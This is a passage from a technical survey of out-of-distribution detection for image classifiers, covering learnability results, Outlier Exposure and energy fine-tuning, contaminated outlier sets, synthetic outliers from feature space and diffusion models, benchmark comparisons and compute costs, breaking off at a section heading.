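A toy example gives the intuition, though it is not the formal proof. Suppose inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, and the training set contains 1,000 of them. In the first case, every number in the interval is ID, and OOD inputs lie outside it. In the second, the ID data are a billion particular numbers scattered across the interval, and the OOD data are another billion scattered between them. The same training set could come from either case. A detector that accepts the whole interval fails in the second case, and one that accepts only the training numbers fails in the first. A larger training set doesn't help, because the second case could contain still more numbers.

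Detection is still learnable in some cases. For fully connected networks and non-overlapping distributions, it is learnable if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images technically meet this condition, but there are about $10^{7398}$ possible colour images of CIFAR's size, so the guarantee has no practical value. Detection is also learnable when there are finitely many possible ID distributions and each has one detector that is nearly the best possible for the ID data and for every OOD distribution that may accompany it. Fang and colleagues conclude that nobody should expect one detector to work everywhere.

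Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, also consider a weaker guarantee, in which the number of samples needed may depend on the distribution. They show that even this is impossible if the only assumption is that the ID and OOD distributions don't overlap. It becomes possible if a gap wider than some known distance $\tau$ separates ID from OOD inputs. If the ID data also fit within a region of known size, the number of samples can be fixed in advance, which is the stronger guarantee. An assumption that the probability densities are smooth can replace the gap.

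Their learner accepts an input only if the training data rule out its being OOD. With a gap of $\tau$ between ID and OOD inputs, it accepts every input within $\tau$ of a training point, which makes it a nearest-neighbour detector. However, the training points must cover the ID region densely enough. If the region is ten times as wide as $\tau$, this takes on the order of 10 points in one dimension, 100 in two and $10^{20}$ in twenty.

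A detector therefore needs some information beyond the ID samples, such as outliers or an assumption about distance. Detectors that compare new inputs with the training set rely on such an assumption. Training with outliers doesn't remove the impossibility, because the outliers come from one OOD distribution and later inputs may come from another.

### What the network learns from outliers

How much depends on the particular outliers becomes clear from what an ideal network would learn. Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues (2022), in *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection*, calculated this for several methods, assuming unlimited data and a perfectly trained network. The central quantity is the probability $q(x)$ that an input $x$ from the mixed training stream is ID and not an outlier:

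$$q(x) = \frac{p_{\text{in}}(x)}{p_{\text{in}}(x) + c\, p_{\text{out}}(x)}$$

Here $p_{\text{in}}$ and $p_{\text{out}}$ are the probability densities of the ID data and the chosen outliers, and $c$ is the number of outliers per ID image. Since $q(x)$ increases with the ratio $p_{\text{in}}(x)/p_{\text{out}}(x)$, both rank inputs the same way. Bitterwolf and colleagues prove that energy fine-tuning produces this ranking. A plain two-class network that separates ID images from outliers also produces it.

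Outlier Exposure differs slightly. For any input $x$, a share $q(x)$ of the training examples there are ID images with class labels, and the rest are outliers whose target is $1/K$ for every class. Cross-entropy is lowest when the prediction equals the average target, so the ideal softmax confidence is

$$S(x) = q(x)\,\max_y p(y \mid x, \text{ID}) + \frac{1 - q(x)}{K}$$

Outlier Exposure's score combines the density ratio with the classifier's certainty about the class. In a ten-class network, for example, an input with $q = 0.8$ that clearly belongs to one class scores 0.82, while an input with $q = 0.9$ that could equally well belong to either of two classes scores 0.46. Energy fine-tuning would rank the second input higher. Ranking by $q$ alone is optimal if future OOD inputs come from the same distribution as the outliers. The classifier's certainty is a useful safeguard when they come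 from a very different distribution, because $q$ is then less informative.

The choice of outliers affects the ratio through $p_{\text{out}}$. Suppose an input has an ID density of 2. If its density among the outliers is 8, the ratio is 0.25, and the detector treats the input as suspicious. With a different set of outliers, that density might be 0.5 and the ratio 4, and the detector would accept the input. If the outliers are uniform noise, the ratio reduces to the ID density. Bitterwolf and colleagues argue that this is why density alone detects OOD images poorly, since a network that learns to tell photographs from noise learns little about other photographs.

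Their experiments mostly confirm that the methods are closely related. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with OpenImages, a collection of web photographs, as outliers. The average FPR95 for CIFAR-10 was 15.2% with Outlier Exposure and 18.6% with energy fine-tuning, compared with 53.0% for ordinary training. For CIFAR-100, the corresponding averages were 35.0%, 35.9% and 67.6%. Energy fine-tuning therefore did not show the clear advantage it had in the experiments by Liu and colleagues. It also reduced CIFAR-100 accuracy from 77.2% to 73.5%, while Outlier Exposure left it unchanged.

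A reject class trained on the same outliers did about as well as Outlier Exposure. Hendrycks and colleagues had found reject classes less competitive, perhaps partly because of how the detector computes its score. On CIFAR-10, the network with a reject class had an average FPR95 of 18.8% when the score was the reject class's probability and 16.5% when it was the largest probability among the known classes.

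The averages conceal a weakness, which shows up when the results are split by test set (FPR95 in the usual definition):

| Known classes | OOD test images | Ordinary training | Outlier Exposure | Energy fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 47.9% | 9.6% | 10.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | Faces | 76.0% | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 60.4% | 54.1% | 65.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | House numbers | 75.5% | 47.4% | 39.5% |
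| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 80.6% | 84.6% | 92.8% |

Training with outliers greatly improved detection of far-OOD images but barely helped with near-OOD images, and three of the four near-OOD results were worse than with ordinary training. The density ratio may explain why. Both CIFAR collections are labelled subsets of 80 Million Tiny Images, so their pictures share a source and a style that OpenImages photographs lack. A network can separate CIFAR-10 from OpenImages partly by that style, and CIFAR-100 pictures then look like ID images. This explanation is inferred from the results, which it fits well. The energy score, which depends only on the ratio, did worse on near-OOD images than Outlier Exposure, which also uses the classifier's certainty.

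### Choosing the outliers

#### Size and diversity

The variety of the outliers seems to matter more than their number. Hendrycks and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 classifier with different numbers of CIFAR-100 classes as outliers and measured AUPR, the area under the precision-recall curve, which is higher when the detector's flags stay accurate as it catches more OOD inputs. Ten outlier classes gave an AUPR of 78.5%, 30 gave 85.1% and 50 gave 85.3%; adding more classes barely helped.

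Each CIFAR-100 class has 500 training images, so adding classes probably also added images, and this test can't fully separate the two effects. Comparing two outlier sets of 50,000 images each separates them better. Using the CIFAR-10 training images, which cover only ten classes, as outliers for a CIFAR-100 classifier brought hardly any improvement. But 50,000 varied images from 80 Million Tiny Images worked almost as well as the much larger sample in the main experiments, which was only about 1% of that collection.

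The outliers also have to be realistic. A classifier trained with noisy in-distribution images as outliers quickly learned to recognise the noise and became no better at detecting anything else. Outliers from an image generator also helped less than real ones.

#### Closeness to the ID data

If outliers differ from ID data in some superficial way, the network can learn that difference and ignore the content. For example, if only one of two text sources used capital letters, the network could tell them apart by capitalization alone. Hendrycks and colleagues saw this with text, where detection improved significantly after they preprocessed the outliers to look more like the ID text.

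Moving the outliers closer to the known classes can also make detection worse for some inputs. Giving more weight to the outliers that were hardest for the network improved detection of the hardest OOD inputs but made detection of noise slightly worse. A sensible collection therefore contains both images that resemble the known classes and images that plainly don't.

#### ID images among the outliers

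A large collection scraped from the web will contain some pictures of the known classes, such as cats and trucks, even after exact copies of the training images are removed. These pictures give the network conflicting training signals, because the first part of the loss rewards confidence about cats and the second part penalises it.

Fukuda and Aizawa (2024), in *Taylor Outlier Exposure*, measured the damage by mixing known proportions of CIFAR images into the outliers. They also tested a modified loss, TaylorOE. The table gives the FPR95 of the energy score after fine-tuning, averaged over six OOD test sets.

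| Real outliers in the set | CIFAR-10, standard loss | CIFAR-10, TaylorOE | CIFAR-100, standard loss | CIFAR-100, TaylorOE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 4.3% | 4.3% | 50.1% | 41.5% |
| 90% | 4.6% | 4.5% | 50.5% | 42.1% |
| 50% | 6.6% | 5.2% | 57.8% | 42.8% |
| 10% | 16.8% | 8.7% | 78.0% | 50.9% |
| 5% | 28.1% | 11.4% | 82.3% | 61.3% |

Without outlier training, the energy score had an FPR95 of 33.4% on CIFAR-10 and 74.7% on CIFAR-100. A little contamination therefore does almost no harm. Heavy contamination removes most of the benefit of outlier training on CIFAR-10, and on CIFAR-100 it makes the detector worse than with no outlier training.

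ID images do disproportionate damage because the network is usually confident about them. A confident prediction gives most classes a probability near zero, where $-\log p$ is very large, so a hidden ID image tends to have a higher outlier loss than a real outlier. Fukuda and Aizawa limit the loss by replacing $-\log p$ with the first $t$ terms of its Taylor series:

$$-\log p \;\approx\; \sum_{n=1}^{t} \frac{(1-p)^n}{n}$$

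The sum stays finite as $p$ approaches zero. Differentiating with respect to $\log p$ shows that the standard loss pushes every class's log-probability upwards with the same strength, while the truncated version multiplies that strength by $1 - (1-p)^t$. With $t = 30$, the push keeps 96% of its strength for a class with probability 10%, and 0.003% for a class with probability one in a million. Training therefore still evens out uncertain predictions but has little effect on very confident ones.

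(The published formula has $n!$ in place of $n$, which is not the series for $-\log p$. With $n!$, the terms would shrink so fast that changing $t$ from 30 to 300 would make no noticeable difference, yet the researchers found that the choice of $t$ matters.)

The same property also keeps training from correcting the network on real outliers about which it is very confident, which are the ones a detector most needs to learn from. The best $t$ varied with the amount of contamination, the number of classes and the test data, so $t$ has to be tuned.

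#### The withdrawal of 80 Million Tiny Images

Much of the early evidence comes from 80 Million Tiny Images, which its creators withdrew in 2020 after other researchers showed that it contained offensive images. Bitterwolf and colleagues therefore used OpenImages in their main experiments and kept a comparison with the old collection in an appendix. Others, including Fukuda and Aizawa in 2024, continued to use a subset of 300,000 images. A practitioner who uses a different collection can't assume that the published error rates will hold, because $p_{\text{out}}$ has changed.

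### How much depends on resembling the test data

The suitability of the outliers can matter more than their number. The most direct evidence comes from *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, in which Wang, Vaze and Han (2024) changed the outliers and kept the rest of the method the same. With the usual 300,000 images, Outlier Exposure raised the average AUROC of softmax confidence for CIFAR-10 from 93.4% to 98.6%. When they used YFCC15M, a set of about 15 million web photographs, detection was worse than with the 300,000 images.

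They then measured the average distance between the feature vectors of each OOD test set's images and their nearest neighbours among the outliers. The detector worked better on test sets that were closer to the outliers. For the small-image benchmarks, the nearest neighbours of OOD test images were usually outliers rather than ID images. The correlation alone could arise because some test sets are harder than others, but together with the result for YFCC15M, it makes resemblance to the outliers a convincing explanation for the detector's performance.

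Wang and colleagues also tried Outlier Exposure at ImageNet scale, with a ResNet-50 and two sets of outliers. All the networks used the largest logit as the detection score. The bird, car and aircraft results in the table come from separate tests, in which the network is trained on some species or models and has to flag others. Each cell gives the AUROC for easier and harder unknown classes.

| Unknown classes | Ordinary training | Outliers from Places | Outliers from YFCC15M |
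|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 80.3% / 75.1% | 82.4% / 75.6% | 79.4% / 72.6% |
| Birds | 88.3% / 79.3% | 79.2% / 73.8% | 75.2% / 70.3% |
| Cars | 94.0% / 82.2% | 91.0% / 78.7% | 84.0% / 71.3% |
| Aircraft | 90.7% / 82.6% | 88.4% / 79.2% | 74.2% / 66.6% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that Outlier Exposure struggles at large scale. On ImageNet, however, the effects were small, with a slight improvement from training on scene photographs from Places and a slight loss from YFCC15M. The large losses were on birds, cars and aircraft. Photographs of scenery contain little that would help a network distinguish an unknown bird species from a known one, and training on them seems to have disturbed what the network had already learned.

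Scale alone doesn't explain the failures, because Hendrycks and colleagues had improved a network trained on 1.8 million Places365 photographs by using ImageNet-22K as outliers. Their SVHN result also shows that outliers don't always need to resemble the test data. House numbers are so unlike other images that almost any varied collection of outliers may teach the network to tell them apart, but ordinary photographs of objects are not so clearly distinct.

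Zhang and colleagues' OpenOOD v1.5 benchmark shows the same dependence. On CIFAR-100, Outlier Exposure reached an AUROC of 88.3% on near-OOD images, while the best training-free score reached 81.1%. But the training outliers came from ImageNet, as did Tiny ImageNet, one of the two near-OOD test sets. They shared a source and style, though not classes, and this similarity probably explains some of the seven-point advantage. On the far-OOD images for ImageNet-200, a 200-class subset of ImageNet, Outlier Exposure reached 89.0% and the best training-free score 93.9%. The training outliers there came from the other 800 ImageNet classes, which resemble the known classes more than they resemble the far-OOD images.

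The benchmark includes no outlier training for the full ImageNet-1K. The 800 classes that served as outliers for ImageNet-200 are known classes there, so they can't be used as outliers. Trying it would require finding another collection, removing every picture of the 1,000 known classes and making sure that it doesn't overlap with the test data. The results with Places and YFCC15M suggest that this effort may bring little benefit.

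### When suitable outliers are hard to get

Suitable outliers can be hard to collect in medical imaging. For a diagnostic model, useful outliers would be scans of diseases missing from the training set, made with the same kind of equipment. Few scans of rare diseases exist, privacy rules make it harder for hospitals to share them, and nobody can collect scans of a disease that doctors haven't yet described.

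Web photographs are plentiful, but a network can easily distinguish them from X-rays without learning anything about disease. Training on them may still help it reject a scan of the wrong body part or a file uploaded by mistake. Unlabelled scans from the hospital's own archive are also easy to get and have the right style, but most of them will show healthy patients or known diseases. If only one archive scan in twenty were a real outlier, the set would be as contaminated as the worst one that Fukuda and Aizawa tested, with which standard Outlier Exposure made the CIFAR-100 detector worse than no outlier training. A specialist could sort the scans by hand, but this would take time beyond the few minutes of fine-tuning.

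## Training without collected outliers, and what training costs

A hospital that can't find suitable outliers can still use a training-based method that doesn't need them. Some create artificial outliers, either from the training data or with an image generator, and others give the network an extra task or change its loss. The survey by Lu and colleagues lists further families, including methods that try to reconstruct the input and those that pull each class's feature vectors towards a common prototype.

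### Artificial outliers in feature space

Du, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *VOS*, create outliers as feature vectors instead of images, because feature vectors contain far fewer numbers and are easier to model. VOS (virtual outlier synthesis) assumes that the feature vectors of each class $k$ follow a Gaussian distribution with its own mean $\mu_k$ and a covariance $\Sigma$ that all classes share. Partway through training, it begins to repeat these steps:

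1. Store the most recent feature vectors of each class, up to 1,000, and compute the means and the shared covariance from them.
2. Draw 10,000 random vectors from each class's Gaussian.
3. Keep the vector with the lowest probability density as an outlier $v$.
4. Compute the energy scores of the training images and the outliers, and train the network to tell the two groups apart.

With $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$ and a small extra network $g$ that turns an energy score into a logit for "ID", the loss for classification is

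$$L = -\log p_y(x) + 0.1\left[-\log \sigma\big(g(S_{\text{energy}}(x))\big) - \log\Big(1 - \sigma\big(g(S_{\text{energy}}(v))\big)\Big)\right]$$

The outliers are already feature vectors, so only the last linear step of the network has to process them.

These outliers lie close to the known classes. If feature vectors contain 512 numbers and actually follow a Gaussian, a typical vector lies about 22.6 standard deviations from its class mean. The most extreme of 10,000 vectors lies about 25.3 standard deviations away, only 12% farther.

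Du and colleagues tested VOS mainly on object detection, where a network has to find and label several objects in one picture. With 20 known classes and unknown objects from the COCO image collection, VOS reached an AUROC of 88.7% using artificial outliers, compared with 83.7% for the plain energy score. Outlier Exposure, which uses real outliers, did slightly better at 90.2%.

The gap was much wider on CIFAR-10, where VOS reduced the energy score's FPR95 from 33.0% to 24.9%. Liu and colleagues had reduced it to 3.3% by fine-tuning on real outliers. Both papers start from 33.0%, averaged over six test sets, so the results seem comparable.

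VOS is also sensitive to its settings, although Du and colleagues call its loss "completely hyperparameter-free" because it has no energy margins to choose. In their tuning experiments, FPR95 was 54.7% when they used the least probable vector of each 10,000 and 76.3% when they used the ten least probable. Increasing the weight of the outlier term from 0.1 to 0.5 raised FPR95 to 99.3% and ruined the network's ability to find known objects.

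### Dropping the Gaussian assumption

Real feature vectors may not follow a Gaussian, so *Non-Parametric Outlier Synthesis* (NPOS; Tao, Du and colleagues, 2023) looks for the edge of the data directly. It scales every feature vector to length one and measures the distance from each to its $k$-th nearest neighbour among the stored training vectors. Vectors with large distances lie at the edge. NPOS adds random noise to each edge vector about 1,000 times, keeps the candidates farthest from the training data and trains a small network to separate them from ID vectors.

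For example, if the training values are 0, 1, 2, 3 and 7 and $k=1$ (ignoring the scaling), then 7 is farthest from its nearest neighbour and counts as the edge. Adding noise to 7 might give 6.5 and 7.8, which are 0.5 and 0.8 away from the nearest training value. NPOS keeps 7.8 because it is farther away.

Noise can also move a vector back among the training data. *OVOR* (2024), which uses NPOS in a method for adding new classes to a classifier, warns that some outliers made this way lie among the training samples and have energy scores very far from the target for outliers. Training on them does the same kind of harm as training on pictures of cats in a collection of supposed outliers.

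Tao and colleagues tested NPOS on 100 ImageNet classes by fine-tuning the last two blocks of CLIP, a large pretrained image–text model. NPOS had an average FPR95 of 5.8%, compared with 19.2% for VOS. However, NPOS also uses a different classification loss, which packs each class more tightly in feature space. Tao and colleagues separated the two effects:

| Outliers | Ordinary cross-entropy | Loss that packs classes tightly |
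|---|---|---|
| VOS (Gaussian) | 19.2% | 15.1% |
| NPOS (nearest neighbours) | 17.9% | 5.8% |

With ordinary cross-entropy, the new way of choosing outliers lowered FPR95 by only about one point. It helped much more when the classes were already compact.

The 5.8% figure also depends on well-chosen settings. It is the best result in separate sweeps over the number of noisy candidates, the number of stored vectors and the temperature in the loss. With 600 candidates per edge vector instead of 1,000, FPR95 was 19.3%, and with 1,400 it was 10.6%. On all 1,000 ImageNet classes, NPOS's advantage was small. It had an FPR95 of 37.9% and an AUROC of 91.2%, while a nearest-neighbour score on an ordinarily fine-tuned network had 42.2% and 91.0%.

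### Outliers from image generators

Other methods generate complete images. The early ones used a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one network learns to produce images while another learns to tell them from real ones. Lee and colleagues trained a GAN together with a classifier, so that the GAN produced images near the classifier's decision boundary and the classifier learned to classify them with low confidence.

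Hendrycks and colleagues reran this method in 2018 with the published code, then fine-tuned the resulting networks on real outliers. FPR95 here follows the reversed definition, the share of ID images wrongly flagged as OOD.

| Known classes | Training | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 32.3% | 88.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | GAN outliers | 37.3% | 89.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | GAN, then real outliers | 11.8% | 97.2% |
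| CIFAR-100 | Ordinary | 66.6% | 67.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | GAN outliers | 66.2% | 69.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | GAN, then real outliers | 49.0% | 77.9% |

Real outliers helped far more than GAN-generated ones. The comparison somewhat disadvantages the GAN, because Hendrycks and colleagues used its default settings, whereas Lee and colleagues had tuned it separately for each kind of OOD data. But such tuning isn't possible in practice, since the kind of OOD data is unknown in advance. GANs of that time couldn't reliably generate larger images, so the comparison covers only the two CIFAR datasets.

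Image generators have improved enormously since then. Diffusion models start from random noise and remove a little of it at each step until a picture emerges. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *GOOD*, steer this process with the classifier that needs a detector. (The "training-free" in the paper's subtitle refers to the steering. The classifier still needs fine-tuning.) The procedure has five steps:

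1. Give the diffusion model Stable Diffusion a prompt such as "A high-quality image of the hen", and start from random noise.
2. At each step, take the model's current estimate of the finished picture and pass it through the classifier.
3. Measure how unusual the picture is. One version of the method uses the energy score, and the other uses the distance to the $k$-th nearest training image in feature space.
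4. Compute the gradient of this measure with respect to the picture, and change the picture slightly in the direction that makes it more unusual.
5. Use the finished pictures as outliers to fine-tune the classifier, with a loss much like that of VOS.

The result might be a hen with a distorted comb or claws. If the changes are too small, the picture still shows a normal hen and gives the classifier a wrong training signal. If they are too large, the picture is so easy to recognise as an outlier that the classifier learns little from it. Gao and colleagues therefore combined about 23,000 pictures made with many different step sizes.

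They tested the method on 100 ImageNet classes with a ResNet-34 and four sets of OOD images. The table also includes Dream-OOD and NCIS, two earlier methods that use diffusion models.

| Outliers | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| None (energy score) | 48.7% | 89.5% |
| GAN | 85.4% | 67.0% |
| VOS | 49.0% | 90.0% |
| NPOS | 44.0% | 89.0% |
| Dream-OOD | 38.8% | 92.0% |
| NCIS | 33.9% | 93.3% |
| GOOD, energy score | 30.8% | 92.8% |
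| GOOD, combined score | 17.7% | 96.3% |

Much of the improvement in the last row, the main result, comes from a different detection score, which is a weighted average of the energy score and a nearest-neighbour distance. The weight depends on how much the distances in the whole test set differ from those of held-out ID images, so the detector needs many inputs before it can score one. If only 1% of incoming images were OOD, the two sets of distances would hardly differ, and the combined score would be close to the energy score alone. With the energy score alone, GOOD still performs much better than ordinary training, but only about as well as NCIS.

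It is still unclear whether generated images work as well as real outliers, and Gao and colleagues don't compare the two. A fair test would fine-tune the same classifier separately on each kind of outlier. Generated images do help more than they did in 2018, when GAN outliers raised AUROC by about two points and made FPR95 worse on CIFAR-10.

A diffusion model also doesn't remove the need for outside data, because it was trained on a huge collection of real images. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that this dependence limits the variety of the outliers. On pictures of textures, which Stable Diffusion generates poorly, GOOD had an FPR95 of 19.5%, while NPOS had 9.0% without generating any images. A generator trained on few medical scans would probably be similarly poor at producing plausible images of an unknown disease.

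### Extra tasks

Rotation prediction adds a training task that needs no manual labelling. The training program turns each image by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees, and an additional output of the network predicts the angle. To do this for a picture of a dog, the network has to learn where the head and legs normally are, which it may not need for telling dogs from trucks. During use, the detector combines the class output with the rotation output. It treats an input as suspicious if the network gives no class a high probability and predicts the angles of the input's rotated copies poorly.

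The task only makes sense if the images have a normal orientation. A microscope slide has no natural top, so the network would have nothing to learn.

CSI, which Tack and colleagues introduced in 2020, adds contrastive learning. The program makes two altered copies of each image, for example by cropping it and changing its colours. The network learns to give the copies similar feature vectors $z$ and $z'$, and to make them different from the vectors $z_j$ of other images:

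$$L = -\log \frac{e^{\cos(z,\,z')/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{\cos(z,\,z_j)/\tau}}$$

Here $\cos$ is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, $\tau$ is a constant and the sum runs over all the other copies in the batch, including $z'$. CSI treats a rotated copy as a different image, whereas ordinary contrastive learning might treat it as another version of the same image. Rotated copies therefore serve as a kind of outlier. The network also learns to predict the rotation.

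### Normalising the logits

LogitNorm, by Wei and colleagues (2022), changes only the loss. It removes cross-entropy's reward for ever larger logits by dividing the logits by their length $\lVert f(x) \rVert$ before the softmax:

$$L = -\log \frac{e^{f_y(x)/(\tau \lVert f(x)\rVert)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{f_j(x)/(\tau \lVert f(x)\rVert)}}$$

Dividing the logits 2, 1 and 0 by their length, 2.24, gives 0.89, 0.45 and 0. The logits 10, 5 and 0 are five times as long but give the same result, so the network can lower its loss only by changing the logits relative to one another.

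The temperature $\tau$ has to be small. Logits of length one can differ only so much, which limits the softmax confidence to

$$\frac{1}{1 + (K-1)\,e^{-\sqrt{K/(K-1)}/\tau}}$$

With ten classes and $\tau = 1$, the softmax probability cannot exceed 24%, so the loss would stay large even for perfect answers. With $\tau = 0.1$, the limit is 99.98%. LogitNorm therefore has one setting to tune, $\tau$, but it needs no outliers, additional output or extra images. The detector also normalises the logits when it scores new inputs.

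### Results on a common benchmark

The papers that introduce these methods use different networks and test data, but Zhang and colleagues tested the methods under the same conditions. Each table cell gives the AUROC for near-OOD and far-OOD images.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-200 | ImageNet-1K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Training-free* | | | | |
| Softmax confidence | 88.0 / 90.7 | 80.3 / 77.8 | 83.3 / 90.1 | 76.0 / 85.2 |
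| Energy score | 87.6 / 91.2 | 80.9 / 79.8 | 82.5 / 90.9 | 75.9 / 89.5 |
| Nearest neighbours | 90.6 / 93.0 | 80.2 / 82.4 | 81.6 / 93.2 | 71.1 / 90.2 |
| ASH | 75.3 / 78.5 | 78.2 / 80.6 | 82.4 / 93.9 | 78.2 / 95.7 |
| *Training-based* | | | | |
| VOS | 87.7 / 90.8 | 80.9 / 81.3 | 82.5 / 91.0 | – |
| NPOS | 89.8 / 94.1 | 78.4 / 82.3 | 79.4 / 94.5 | – |
| Rotation prediction | 92.7 / 96.6 | 76.4 / 88.4 | 81.6 / 92.6 | 76.5 / 90.0 |
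| CSI | 89.5 / 92.0 | 71.5 / 66.3 | – | – |
| LogitNorm | 92.3 / 96.7 | 78.5 / 81.5 | 82.7 / 93.0 | 74.6 / 91.5 |

On CIFAR-10, LogitNorm and rotation prediction beat every training-free score, including nearest neighbours. On CIFAR-100, rotation prediction was much better than any training-free score on far-OOD images, and also better than Outlier Exposure (81.4%), but it was worse than plain softmax confidence on near-OOD images.

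On ImageNet-1K, the best results came from ASH, a training-free score that removes many of the network's activations before computing the logits. No training-based method matched it on either kind of image, although LogitNorm, which is training-based, beat nearest neighbours, another training-free score. On CIFAR-10, however, ASH was among the worst.

VOS performed almost the same as the plain energy score on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-200 and slightly better on far-OOD images for CIFAR-100. Du and colleagues found a much larger improvement. NPOS did well on far-OOD images, with the best result for ImageNet-200, but poorly on near-OOD images for CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-200.

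The ImageNet-1K results may underestimate what training can do. Zhang and colleagues used published networks where they could and otherwise fine-tuned a standard one for 30 epochs. They suspect that the more complicated methods need larger networks or longer training. They also tested only one network per method on ImageNet-1K, so small differences between methods in these results mean little.

Training with AugMix did improve detection on ImageNet-1K, although it wasn't designed for that. AugMix trains a classifier on mixtures of randomly altered copies of each image. With ASH as the score, an AugMix-trained network reached 82.2% on near-OOD images, four points more than the standard network. Its classification accuracy was also higher, at 77.6% compared with 76.2%.

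### Counting the computation

The number of forward passes is a simple measure of compute, where one pass runs one image through the network. A training step on one image also computes gradients, which takes about twice as long as the forward pass, so it counts as three passes. ImageNet-1K has 1.28 million training images, so collecting statistics such as class means from all of them takes 1.28 million passes. Fine-tuning for 30 epochs takes $30 \times 3 = 90$ times as many, and adding one outlier per training image doubles that.

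| Work on ImageNet-1K | Forward passes | Multiple of one pass over the data |
|---|---|---|
| Collect statistics | 1.28 million | 1 |
| Fine-tune for 30 epochs | 115 million | 90 |
| The same, with one outlier per image | 230 million | 180 |
| Train from scratch for 100 epochs | 384 million | 300 |
| The same, with eight copies of each image | 3.07 billion | 2,400 |

If a graphics processor (GPU) handled 1,000 images per second, collecting statistics would take 21 minutes, fine-tuning 32 hours and fine-tuning with outliers 64 hours. The training in the last row would take more than a month. It approximates CSI, which uses two altered copies of each image in four orientations.

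Outlier Exposure takes far less compute on small datasets. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so ten epochs with one outlier per image take 3 million passes. The original 100 epochs of classifier training take 15 million, so Outlier Exposure adds about 20%. Each pass also takes much less compute than on ImageNet, because a standard ImageNet input has 49 times as many pixels as a CIFAR image.

Pass counts leave out work done outside the network. VOS draws 10,000 random vectors per class at each training step. For ImageNet-1K and a ResNet-50, which has 2,048-number feature vectors, that is about 20 billion random numbers per batch of images. Fine-tuning only the last layers, however, takes less computation than the pass count suggests, because the program doesn't have to compute gradients for the earlier layers.

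### Measured times

Reported training times range from minutes to days. Energy fine-tuning took six minutes on CIFAR. Tao and colleagues fine-tuned the last two blocks of CLIP on 100 ImageNet classes in 30.8 minutes with NPOS and 30.0 minutes with VOS. When they trained networks from scratch, they used 500 epochs for NPOS and 100 for the ordinary networks to which they applied the training-free scores.

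Diffusion methods take much longer. Gao and colleagues list times for several earlier ones on 100 ImageNet classes. BOOD took about 16.7 hours in total, including 7.5 to generate images and 8.5 to train the classifier. Dream-OOD's three stages took 8.2, 10.1 and 8.5 hours, or almost 27 in total. NCIS took up to 13 hours on eight A100 GPUs, or 104 GPU hours, just to extract the information it uses to create outliers. If the number of generated images grew in proportion to the number of classes, BOOD would take 75 hours to generate the images for ImageNet-1K.

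Gao and colleagues don't report a total time for GOOD. They write that steering makes each image take 5.7 times as long, but that GOOD needs only about a fifth as many images as the earlier methods, which typically generate more than 100,000. Its 23,000 images would take as long as about 131,000 ordinary ones, so generation would take roughly as long as it does for the earlier methods, although GOOD avoids the earlier stages.

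Zhang and colleagues found CSI, VOS and NPOS infeasible on ImageNet-1K with their hardware, two GPUs with 24 GB of memory each. A well-equipped university group therefore could not train an ordinary ImageNet classifier with these methods. On the smaller ImageNet-200, VOS and NPOS ran but CSI did not. Tao and colleagues did run VOS and NPOS on ImageNet-1K, but they fine-tuned only part of a pretrained network.

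Hendrycks and colleagues, by contrast, describe Outlier Exposure as "computationally inexpensive" and write that existing systems can adopt it with low overhead. The pass count for the CIFAR networks supports this. They also note that training from scratch with outliers can give better results than fine-tuning, but it uses most of the computation that fine-tuning saves.

### Costs besides computation

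#### Accuracy

Changing how a classifier is trained can make it worse at its main task. Zhang and colleagues write that most methods lose less than one percentage point of accuracy. In 26 of their 41 results for training-based methods, including those that use collected outliers, accuracy improved or fell by less than one point. CIFAR-100 was the exception, with seven of twelve methods losing more than one point. CSI lost the most, with accuracy falling from 77.3% to 61.6%. LogitNorm lost 0.9 points and Outlier Exposure lost 0.4.

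Even a small loss of accuracy can matter if OOD inputs are rare. On CIFAR-10, LogitNorm reduced accuracy from 95.1% to 94.3%. In the earlier example of 10,000 inputs, 100 of them OOD, the classifier would make about 75 more mistakes on the normal inputs. Even a perfect detector could catch only 100 OOD inputs, many of which a training-free detector would already have caught. Whether the better detection is worth the lost accuracy depends on how harmful each kind of error is.

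Overall accuracy can also hide a drop in accuracy on rare classes. In *MARVEL*, a study of medical images, Anudeep and Sundaresan (2026) argue that Outlier Exposure can divert a network's capacity towards separating ID from OOD inputs, leaving less for classes with few training examples. If a disease makes up 1% of the test images and the classifier's accuracy on it falls from 80% to 40%, overall accuracy drops by only 0.4 points. Anyone who retrains a diagnostic model should therefore check accuracy on each class separately.

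#### Tuning

A training-free detector can store the network's outputs for the validation images once and then try many hyperparameter values on them. A training-based method usually needs a new training run for each combination of values. Trying three values for each of three hyperparameters takes 27 runs. With 30 epochs of fine-tuning each, those runs take 2,430 times the compute of one forward pass over the training data. NPOS has at least eight hyperparameters, and its results changed considerably with some of them. Choosing the values also requires OOD validation data, so a method that trains without outliers may still need some real ones for tuning.

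#### Validation and access to the data

Retraining produces a different classifier, which may make mistakes on inputs the old one handled correctly, even if average accuracy stays the same. A hospital or car manufacturer that has tested its classifier would have to repeat those tests, which could easily cost more than the GPU time. Retraining also requires the original training data, and Zhao, Cao and colleagues (2023) point out in *Distilling the Unknown to Unveil Certainty* that privacy laws may restrict access to it.

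Zhao and colleagues propose training a separate detector and leaving the classifier unchanged. Their method gradually alters random noise to make the classifier more confident in a randomly chosen class. The classifier may already be confident about the early images, although they are still mostly noise. The method therefore mixes its predictions with equal probabilities for all classes, more strongly for earlier images. A second network learns from these corrected predictions to separate ID from OOD inputs. The method can work without the original training data, and only the detector needs new tests because the classifier stays the same. However, every input must pass through two networks.

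#### Slower scoring

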